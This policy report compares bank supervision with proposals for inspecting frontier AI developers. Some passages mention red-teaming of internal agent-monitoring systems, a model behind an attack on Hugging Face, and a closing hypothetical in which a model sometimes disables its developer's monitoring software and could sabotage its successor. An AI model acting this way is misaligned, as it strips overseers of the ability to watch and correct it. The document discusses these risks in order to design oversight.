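Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, did not embed examiners at Credit Suisse, but it inspected the bank often. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) describes a team of about six full-time staff dedicated to Credit Suisse, plus five inspectors who covered both Credit Suisse and its rival UBS. Including specialists elsewhere in the agency, about 58 full-time staff worked on the two banks. From 2018 to 2022, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse and recorded 382 points requiring action, 113 of which it classed as high-risk or critical.

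FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, gave Credit Suisse its worst risk rating in 2020. The following year the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an American investment firm, could not pay its debts, and it had to freeze $10 billion in funds linked to Greensill, a failing finance company. By 2022 FINMA was meeting the chair and top executives several times a month. That summer it asked the bank to prepare to sell parts of its business, and later the whole bank. Clients still lost confidence, even though Credit Suisse had met its capital and liquidity requirements. In March 2023 the authorities arranged a takeover by UBS with state support.

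FINMA blames the limits of its powers for much of this. It could not fine the bank. Unlike British law, Swiss law did not require banks to assign responsibilities to specific executives, which made it harder to prove that any one executive was at fault. FINMA could publicise its enforcement cases only in exceptional circumstances. It could challenge the bank's strategy only by showing that the strategy created risks the bank had not adequately limited or covered with capital.

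Credit Suisse's bonuses particularly frustrated FINMA. Over ten years the bank paid more than 33 billion Swiss francs in variable pay while making a combined net loss. FINMA pressed the bank to cut its bonus pool for 2022 from 1.75 billion francs to 1 billion. It did not order larger cuts because it expected to lose in court.

In a press release, FINMA (2023) cites its numbers of reviews and findings as proof that it "exhausted its options and legal powers". Those numbers measure how active it was, but an agency can issue hundreds of findings without using its strongest powers. FINMA admits that it never tested its authority over pay in court.

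FINMA's decisions on capital are harder to defend. In 2017 a change in the rules for valuing subsidiaries could have made Credit Suisse's main bank look much weaker, and FINMA granted it a "regulatory filter" that softened the effect. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2024 that the filter was lawful but criticised it. In its annual report for 2024, FINMA accepted the complaint that the filter had no limit in time or amount. FINMA had the power to be stricter and chose not to be, so a lack of legal powers explains only part of its failure.

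FINMA also relied heavily on outside auditors. A Swiss bank hires its own regulatory auditor, subject to FINMA's approval. From 2020 to 2022, outside auditors and investigators spent about 67,000 hours a year on Credit Suisse, while FINMA's staff spent about 102,000 hours a year on both large banks together. Outsiders therefore spent more time on Credit Suisse than FINMA did, unless FINMA devoted at least about two-thirds of its hours to that bank. The International Monetary Fund had recommended that FINMA consider appointing the auditors itself and do more of its own inspections.

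Resident examiners would probably not have saved Credit Suisse. They might have noticed some problems earlier, particularly since FINMA repeatedly reprimanded the bank for not telling it enough. But the bank handled Archegos from New York and London rather than Zurich, and FINMA had already found serious problems that it could not get the bank to fix properly.

In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed letting FINMA fine banks and intervene earlier, and requiring banks to record which executives are responsible for what. It also wants UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital, which UBS opposes as too costly. The changes need legislation, and the government did not expect the capital rules to take effect before 2028. In 2026, more than three years after UBS took over Credit Suisse, FINMA still had no power to fine it.

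### Canada and Australia

Six banks dominate Canadian banking. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions assigns each one a lead supervisor, who monitors it from the agency's offices and calls on specialists for on-site reviews. The agency relies more on broad principles and judgement than on detailed rules. It sorts banks into stages of concern, as the PRA does. No Canadian bank failed in the 2008 crisis, and supervision often gets some of the credit. But Canadian banks also had stable deposits and government-backed insurance on many of their mortgages. The government bought large amounts of those mortgages to keep the banks supplied with cash.

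The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) also supervises from outside, and was long known for settling problems in private. It acted more openly at Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, after the bank failed to report more than 53,000 large cash transactions to the authorities. APRA appointed three outsiders to study the bank's culture and published their report in May 2018. It added A$1 billion to the bank's capital requirement until the bank fixed the problems described in the report, and another outside reviewer published regular progress reports. APRA halved the extra requirement in 2020 and removed it in 2022.

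Wells Fargo was under an asset cap for more than seven years. Its problems may have been worse than Commonwealth Bank's, so the comparison doesn't prove that APRA's method was better. But Commonwealth Bank could earn back half the capital by making partial progress, and the public could follow that progress while the work was under way.

The table compares these systems with the OCC's.

| Supervisor | Where the team works | Who inspects on site | Rotation | Main powers | What the public learns |
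|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC (United States) | Inside the bank | The same team, with visiting specialists | Team leader every five years | Fines, limits on business, removal of managers | Formal orders, but not ratings or findings |
| ECB (euro area) | ECB and national supervisors' offices | Separate inspectors, mostly from national authorities | Coordinator every three to five years | Capital requirements, binding measures, penalty payments | Each bank's Pillar 2 requirement |
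| PRA (Britain) | The PRA's offices | PRA staff and outside experts | No term set by law | Capital requirements, fines, action against named managers | Fines, and large banks' capital requirements |
| FINMA (Switzerland) | FINMA's offices | A small inspection team and auditors whom the bank hires | No term set by law | Capital requirements, limits on business, industry bans, but no fines | Enforcement cases only in exceptional circumstances |
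| Superintendent (Canada) | The agency's offices | The agency's supervisors and specialists | No term set by law | Capital requirements, binding directions, taking control of a failing bank | A capital buffer common to the largest banks, but not ratings |
| APRA (Australia) | APRA's offices | APRA's supervisors and specialists | No term set by law | Capital requirements, binding directions, action against responsible executives | Some capital charges and reviews, but not ratings |

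## Who inspects frontier AI developers from inside, and what has been proposed?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, admit inspectors only when they choose to. No American or British agency has a standing right to read these developers' records and question their staff, as bank examiners can at banks. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but the Act does not provide for inspectors based at a company. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would hire safety auditors. Several writers want to go further and have inspectors modelled partly on those at large banks.

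### Government testing

Two government institutes test frontier models with the developers' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under an earlier name. The agreements let CAISI test major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. Both look mainly at what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests reveal much less about how the company trained the model or how its staff use it.

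On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaims any authority to require developers to get a licence or clearance. The government has kept the framework private. In August, Fortune (2026) wrote that it reportedly includes a 30-day review, during which the models stay in high-security environments that log all access. Companies that work with open-weight models, which anyone can download, were unsure whether they could take part.

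The US government can still put heavy pressure on a developer. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Unlike FINMA, which knew Credit Suisse well but had few powers over it, the US government has strong powers over AI developers but little routine knowledge of what happens inside them.

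### Outside evaluators

Researchers from outside government have had more access inside the companies. In March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that its employee David Rein had spent three weeks at Anthropic. Rein tested some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal information and made staff available to answer questions.

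OpenAI allowed a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. Two researchers, Rein and Adam Kaufman of the nonprofit Redwood Research, could read the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff and published an account in October (Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They had deep access, but the exercise amounted to about six weeks of work for one person, or a day and a half for a team of 20 bank examiners.

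Developers also decide how long an investigation lasts after an incident. An OpenAI model was behind a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR was due to spend two days investigating on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI invited it back twice when the first data proved insufficient. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, puts the total at six days and complains that the evaluators then had to explain everything they had not been allowed to do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from several companies' internal agents, likewise relied partly on models and information that the companies chose to share.

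Outside evaluators may get longer access. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on September 12. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge because the assessors do not get employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments to the White House and did not mention the pledge.

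### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. Each company should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas and whether they meet safety requirements. A dedicated team should run the controls, an outside auditor should verify that the controls work, and an independent board committee should review the auditor's reports and oversee any fixes.

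The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce how and when the company will introduce its technical controls |
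| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Each company hires its own auditor, as Swiss banks do, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Basu described the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The signatories called the accord "morally binding" and left room for later federal legislation (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The task force has also told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

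Some states have chosen another kind of private check, in which they authorise independent verification organisations to verify whether developers meet safety standards. In September 2026, California joined the few states with such a scheme, according to Leicht.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Anyone who wants to send inspectors into AI companies must first decide which ones. Legislators have often based coverage on the model, including any that took more than a set amount of computing to train. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small model o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding because its developers had trained it to reason before answering. A 2024 California bill that set the threshold at 10²⁶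 calculations would almost certainly not have covered it.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might protect a secret training method poorly, fail to screen out a saboteur, or quietly abolish a committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models that are fairly safe separately could be dangerous together if one is a skilled agent and the other can explain how to make biological weapons.

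Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This threshold would spare start-ups and should need updating less often, because companies' budgets change more slowly than their models. They take no position on what the covered companies should have to do, so their proposal leaves open who would inspect, with what powers and at whose expense.

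### Government supervisors

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Peter Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes that a government agency supervise these companies. The post summarises his 2025 paper, and GovAI, a research organisation, publishes such posts as their authors' own views. Congress or another legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Public servants would then receive regular reports on the company's work, safety measures and test results. They could also request more documents, interview employees at any level and observe internal meetings.

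At first the supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. Wills mainly argues that nobody yet knows which rules AI needs, so a legislator who writes detailed rules now will probably get them wrong. Supervisors could instead learn from the companies and intervene when they had a reason to. They would also find out about powerful models that a company uses internally but has not announced. In his summary, Wills does not say who would pay.

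A variant called dedicated continuous supervision would assign each major developer its own government team to follow the company all year. Developers now concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model. But a model can do damage before then, for instance if the company uses it to help build its successor and it undermines the successor's safety. An annual inspection or a test before release could miss this.

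The team would have access to whatever evidence the company's own safety staff rely on. That could include records of a model's reasoning, logs of its outputs, and versions of the model without the usual safeguards. For some questions, the team might need to study the model's internal workings or its training data. It would probably not need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The team would not need permanent desks at the company, but it should examine a model's internals on site. Finance regulators usually charge the firms they supervise, and fees could pay for these teams too. The cost would be manageable because only about three to six American companies work at the frontier.

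### Private evaluators with government backing

Leicht proposed in September 2026 that organisations such as METR and Apollo inspect AI developers with the government's backing. A few of their staff would always be present at each developer. They would read its internal chat channels, sit in its cafeteria, look through logs, ask to speak to executives and investigate incidents. They could not order the developer to do anything, but could call an official who had that power. The government would decide what to do with the information.

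Leicht prefers private evaluators because they already have the skills and know the developers' staff, who would be less open with a government agent. He adds that several agencies are competing to control AI policy, and that a private organisation can work for whichever wins. He would start with a simple request from the White House, which he expects developers to comply with because they want to protect their stock market listings and their relations with the administration. Formal contracts and legislation could follow. Government contracts would presumably provide some of the money, but Leicht does not set out a budget.

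Leicht concedes that evaluators who get on well with a company may become reluctant to criticise it. He expects this to be less of a problem once the government requires access, because the company could no longer refuse to invite a critical evaluator back. That would remove a material incentive to be lenient, but Leicht acknowledges that the social one would remain. The government would therefore need people capable of checking the evaluators. There are also few evaluators to choose from, and Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job.

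### An industry body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for AI. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. According to Leicht, by September many observers expected the idea either to fail or to produce a weak body.

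Mark Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, has the most detailed plan. Any developer with a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would have to join. The supervising agency could later replace that threshold with a test of what models can do. The body's own examiners would audit a developer's choice of data, its training methods and its monitoring of models after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone could use it, even inside the company.

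The body could impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. The supervising agency, which Thomas would create from CAISI, could suspend a model or impose large fines. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the agency, then to a federal court. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, and a candidate would need majority support from both groups.

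Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer would provide much of the money. The law would set a minimum and maximum levy. Making the body's rules binding would require legislation. Until then, Thomas suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary version and favour its members when the government buys AI.

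### Objections to government inspectors

Concern about political interference has shaped the alternatives more than any other objection. An official who can delay a product at their discretion could use that power to punish a company the president dislikes. Leicht points out that the Chinese Communist Party places its people in companies across most of the industry, and he considers direct embedding by the American government too intrusive. Wills accepts that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions but argues that much depends on how the agency is designed and whom it hires. That argument is harder to rely on now that, as Thomas writes, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

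Thomas would give control of the rules to a private board whose members the president cannot remove. This protects the board better than the companies, since the supervising agency could still change the rules and punish developers directly. He would limit both powers to a defined list of subjects and have courts review their use. Leicht's plan keeps officials away from the companies' secrets but leaves the final decision to the White House. He calls this objectionable but defends it as the best arrangement available soon.

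The government would also struggle to find people who understand the work. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn that much. Wills replies that an agency can offer the chance to serve the public and make important decisions, and that its staff would gain expertise by supervising. This may attract some good people, but a new agency would need many before it could teach new staff much. Even experts haven't agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe. Supporters of supervision see this as a reason to rely on inspectors' judgement instead of fixed rules, but it also makes poor judgement harder to recognise.

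Inspectors could also leak secrets or attract spies. The most sensitive secrets are a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Attackers have targeted at least one private evaluator, METR (2026), stealing a key to public AI models in March and probing its systems in May, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Wills calls for strong security at the agency. Inspectors could also study the weights only on the developer's premises and never take a copy. That should prevent most thefts from the agency's systems, but an inspector could still pass on what they learned.

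Critics also worry that the agency, created to prevent catastrophes, might expand to handle privacy, discrimination and other complaints about AI, which would burden companies and distract inspectors from the gravest risks. Wills proposes writing a narrow remit into the law and leaving other harms to other regulators. Politicians are more likely to respect that limit if those regulators can deal with the complaints.

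### What exists, what companies have promised and what is only proposed

The table covers American and British arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Status | Arrangement | Inspector | Access | Power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Testing agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Government scientists | Models that developers submit | None under the agreements |
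| Exists | Three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI | One or two outside researchers | Internal systems, documents and staff | None |
| Exists | OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 | Four outside assessors | Less than an employee's, according to Mowshowitz | None |
| Exists in law | State verification schemes | Private bodies that a state authorises | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
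| Promised | White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Enough to verify internal controls | None; the auditor reports to a board committee |
| Promised | Anthropic's and Altman's pledges | Independent evaluators | The same as an employee's | None announced |
| Proposed | Wills's supervision | Public servants | Reports, documents, meetings and staff | Delaying releases, requiring changes, revoking licences |
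| Proposed | Dedicated continuous supervision | A government team for each company | All the evidence the safety staff use | Much the same as under Wills's plan |
| Proposed | Leicht's embedded evaluators | Private organisations with government backing | Chat channels, logs and executives | None of their own; they can alert officials |
| Proposed | Thomas's version of FINRA | An industry-funded body's examiners | Data selection, training and monitoring | Extra testing; the supervising agency can suspend models and impose large fines |
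| Proposed | Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based regulation | Left open | Left open | Left open |

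## Which lessons from banks apply to inspectors at AI developers?

Bank supervision offers useful lessons about how to organise inspectors, such as who should choose them and how long a problem they find may go unresolved, but it is much less help in judging whether an AI model is safe. Nobody has tried these lessons with a permanent team of inspectors at an AI developer, so their value depends on how closely the two industries resemble each other.

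### Where the industries are alike

The Federal Reserve's programme for the largest banks covers eight firms, and only about three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI. A government could therefore afford a dedicated team for each company. Six teams of 20, roughly the size of a New York Fed team in 2014, would need 120 people, and finding them would be harder than paying them. If each cost $1 million a year, Thomas's estimate for a good AI engineer, the teams would cost $120 million a year. The three federal bank agencies were spending about $3.9 billion a year on supervision around 2020.

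Banks and AI developers can also harm people who have no say in their decisions. For example, if a developer's model helped someone attack a power grid, people outside the company would bear some of the harm.

Large banks and AI developers are complicated, change constantly and know far more about their own work than officials do. Wills points out that governments already supervise companies in other fields where the companies have more expertise, such as aviation and drug safety. At JPMorgan Chase, the London traders knew what they had bought, so an examiner could have exposed the problem by asking the right person a good question. AI developers, however, do not fully understand their own models, so even an honest and well-informed manager may not be able to tell an inspector whether a model would sabotage its successor. Inspectors at AI developers would therefore have to do more of their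 own testing than bank examiners do.

### Where they differ

Supervisors can measure a bank's capital and require more of it. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so the European Central Bank can raise a badly run bank's requirement without proving which loans will go wrong. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a model's safety, and a developer has no equivalent of capital to hold against mistakes nobody foresaw. Capital requirements are not a complete safeguard for banks either, since Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both met theirs shortly before they collapsed.

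Thousands of American banks have failed, so economists can check which warning signs came before the failures. AI developers have had security incidents but no catastrophe, so an inspector who thinks a weakness is dangerous has no similar cases to compare it with.

AI companies also change faster than banks. The New York Fed's supervisory findings that closed between 2011 and 2014 had taken an average of 1.4 years to resolve. According to *What Should Be Done*, an essay on AI policy, developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. A finding that took as long to resolve as the New York Fed's could easily outlast the model it was about. An unnecessary delay of a few weeks would also cost a developer much more than it would most banks.

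Finally, a bank needs a government charter to operate and government deposit insurance to attract ordinary savers, whereas an AI developer needs no licence to train or use a model. Officials do have informal power. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). But this kind of pressure works less well on a company that keeps a model for its own use than on one that wants to release it.

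### Resident or visiting inspectors

The evidence from banks moderately supports on-site inspections, but gives very little support for stationing inspectors on site permanently. The inspectors who changed banks' lending in Italy and Portugal were visitors, and nobody has measured what a permanent presence adds. An inspector could read an AI developer's test results, logs and chat channels from a government office, except for material too sensitive to leave the company.

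Physical presence has a clearer purpose at a nuclear power station. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its resident inspector programme in 1978 and has at least two residents at each plant. They visit control rooms, check equipment, and watch operators and repairs. A leaking pipe may not appear in any record until someone sees it. At an AI developer, most of the dangerous activity would take place on servers, so an inspector walking around the office would mainly see people at computers.

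Nuclear inspectors also hear safety concerns from plant employees, and inspectors at AI developers could hear them from staff too. At Wells Fargo, sales staff told reporters about the pressure to cheat, while the examiners mostly met managers. A worried AI researcher might talk to an inspector in the cafeteria but never write to an agency. Regular visits and a confidential way to contact inspectors might provide much of this benefit without stationing them on site permanently.

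In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that it expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. It is keeping the two resident inspectors at each operating plant and reducing the inspections that visiting regional teams do. An AI inspectorate short of money should probably keep its visiting specialists and cut resident inspectors, because the specialists could test models and compare companies.

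### Government staff or approved third parties

Bank experience gives fairly strong reasons not to let a company choose its own inspector, as Swiss banks choose their own auditors. An inspector's judgment can also depend on who sends them, since federal examiners were harsher than state examiners on the same American banks. But the bank evidence can't show whether inspectors should be civil servants, because no major country has left the supervision of its largest banks entirely to private firms.

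Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied the narrower problem of how to make developers protect their models from theft and misuse. They examined seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and compared possible designs for AI. They expected mandatory government standards, with inspections and the power to suspend operations, to provide the most security and cost companies the most. An industry body might have to set lenient standards to attract members. These are informed judgements about hypothetical designs, so they are weaker evidence than results from a working system.

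A government could choose private evaluators itself, since they already have the skills, and pay them from a levy. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Lori Trahan's office, would instead require each of the largest developers to hire a government-licensed private inspector. The developer would apparently choose among the licensed inspectors, which would repeat part of the Swiss problem. The bill would require GAO to report every year on whether the inspectors were independent of the industry.

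### Rotation against depth of knowledge

Bank supervision offers only weak guidance on how long an inspector should stay. Supervisors have set limits ranging from three to ten years, apparently without testing any of them. The NRC allows its resident inspectors seven years at a plant and discourages them from joining social activities with its employees. In 1980, Congress raised concerns that residents might lose their objectivity and that one resident might not be able to understand everything at a plant (NRC 1999). But the agency also had trouble keeping experienced people. The NRC (1997) reported that its residents had less experience on average than before, and that the rate at which they left the programme had risen for four years in a row.

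Rotating inspectors may do less harm at an AI developer than at a bank, because much of what an inspector learns about a particular model will soon be out of date. Knowledge of who makes the decisions and whose assurances to trust lasts longer. Terms of two or three years, with only part of the team moving at once, would be a reasonable start, but they are a guess, and the shortage of experts might make even these terms difficult.

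### Secret or published findings

The best reason for keeping bank findings secret is that publishing them could cause a run, and AI developers have no depositors. The argument that secrecy makes managers candid still applies, but nobody has tested it well even at banks. AI developers also have a further reason for secrecy, because an attacker could use a report on a weak safeguard to get around it.

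Together these points favour publishing findings with the dangerous details removed. Australia's regulator published a critical report on Commonwealth Bank without causing a run, which is encouraging but only one case. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 30 days to publish each inspection report. It could remove trade secrets and security details but would have to explain what kind of material it had removed and why. Publication would also let outsiders see when a finding recurs, which they could not do when Wells Fargo repeatedly missed its deadlines.

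### Discretion or automatic triggers

There is strong evidence from banking that supervisors with complete discretion often wait too long to act. It is less clear what would work better. Rules that require action when a bank's capital falls below a set level usually take effect late, and AI has no measure comparable to capital. A developer that had to stop work whenever a model failed a test would also have a reason to write easier tests.

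A deadline could force officials to make a decision without dictating what they decide. For example, if a company had not corrected a serious finding within 30 days, a named official might have to order a remedy or explain in writing why none was necessary. The FDIC has a milder rule of this kind, but nobody appears to have measured its effect, and its deadline of a full examination cycle would be much too long for AI.

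### A failed test and an unreleased model

Suppose a developer tests a new model on coding tasks that give it chances to disable the company's monitoring software, and the model sometimes disables it. The company's published policy requires a model to pass this test before staff use it widely. Six weeks later, an inspector discovers that hundreds of researchers are using the model to write code for its successor.

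An inspector with an employee's access could read the test report, the usage logs and the message in which an executive approved an exception. The inspector should also find out whether the test was faulty or the company has since blocked the model from touching the monitoring software. Rerunning the test would help, as would asking several people separately why the company allowed the exception. An auditor who saw only summaries might learn only that the model was still under evaluation. Checks that depend on a release could miss the problem, because this model has no release date. For example, Google's proposal for an industry body would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

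Without a statutory power, the inspector would normally go to the company's head of safety and then to a board committee. That might be enough if the exception was an oversight. If the company stood by its decision, a confidentiality agreement could prevent the inspector from telling the government. Even without one, the inspector might not know which office to call. CAISI tests models, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the White House's AI task force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on security incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of them has clear authority to stop a company from using a model in its own research.

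An official could still phone the chief executive, which is how Leicht expects his system to work at first, and the company might agree within hours. Developers do sometimes stop voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, paused training of its most capable models in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If a company refused, the official would have to threaten something else the company wanted, such as its next release. California's frontier AI law (reproduced by Counsel Stack) recognises that a developer's own use of a model can create catastrophic risk. The state can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its published safety framework, but a fine would not necessarily stop the work.

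The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The inspector would have a right to see unredacted records and systems and to question staff. The bill sets these time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The inspector refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary | 72 hours after reaching that conclusion |
| The Secretary issues a provisional order | None; the order takes effect on delivery |
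| The developer requests a hearing | 10 days after delivery |
| The Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days after receiving the request |
| The provisional order expires | At most 45 days after delivery |
| A final order expires | 90 days, renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding |

The Secretary would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this in an emergency. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, but it wouldn't automatically cover code the model had already written.

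The bill sets a deadline for the inspector's referral but none for the Secretary's response. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors took many months to decide what to do about weaknesses they had found. The legal standard could cause further delay. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To justify an order, that risk must be present or impending. The company would argue that disabling some software in a test falls far short of this standard, and the Secretary would have the burden of proof at the hearing.

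If the inspector also thought the danger fell short, the next report would recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to respond and the inspector another seven to judge the response, but the bill does not clearly require the company to make the corrections. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million a day if the company was violating its own safety framework. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly criticizes it for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events.

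The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both chambers in November, but it is not yet clear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*). That bill would probably not help here, because the model has not yet caused any harm.

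### Could the precedent mislead?

A critic could accept all of these lessons and still reject the comparison, because governments can recover from mistakes about banks. When a bank fails, the insurance fund pays its depositors, investigators publish what went wrong and supervisors can change their methods. A comparable mistake about AI might be irreversible. Bank examiners have also often found a problem and then acted too late, despite well over a century of practice. Inspectors at AI developers could even do harm by convincing the public that the danger is under control. At Wells Fargo, a superficial examination gave executives a favourable letter to point to while the cheating continued. On this view, governments ought to restrict AI development, and the bank precedent encourages them to monitor it instead.

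This is a strong argument against relying on inspectors alone, but restrictions also depend on inspectors. A ban on using models that fail a safety test would achieve little if nobody outside the company could see the results. Inspectors could reduce the false reassurance by reporting what they were unable to examine, as the FRONTIER Act would require.

The best evidence from banking also suggests that inspectors can be useful without a precise measure of risk. Examiners lent to Dallas by other districts curbed risk-taking at institutions they knew nothing about, though the abuses there were crude. An AI developer that ignores its own failed test is a similarly plain case, because an inspector only has to compare what the company does with what it promised. The evidence from banks gives much less reason to expect inspectors to catch a danger that the company's own tests missed.
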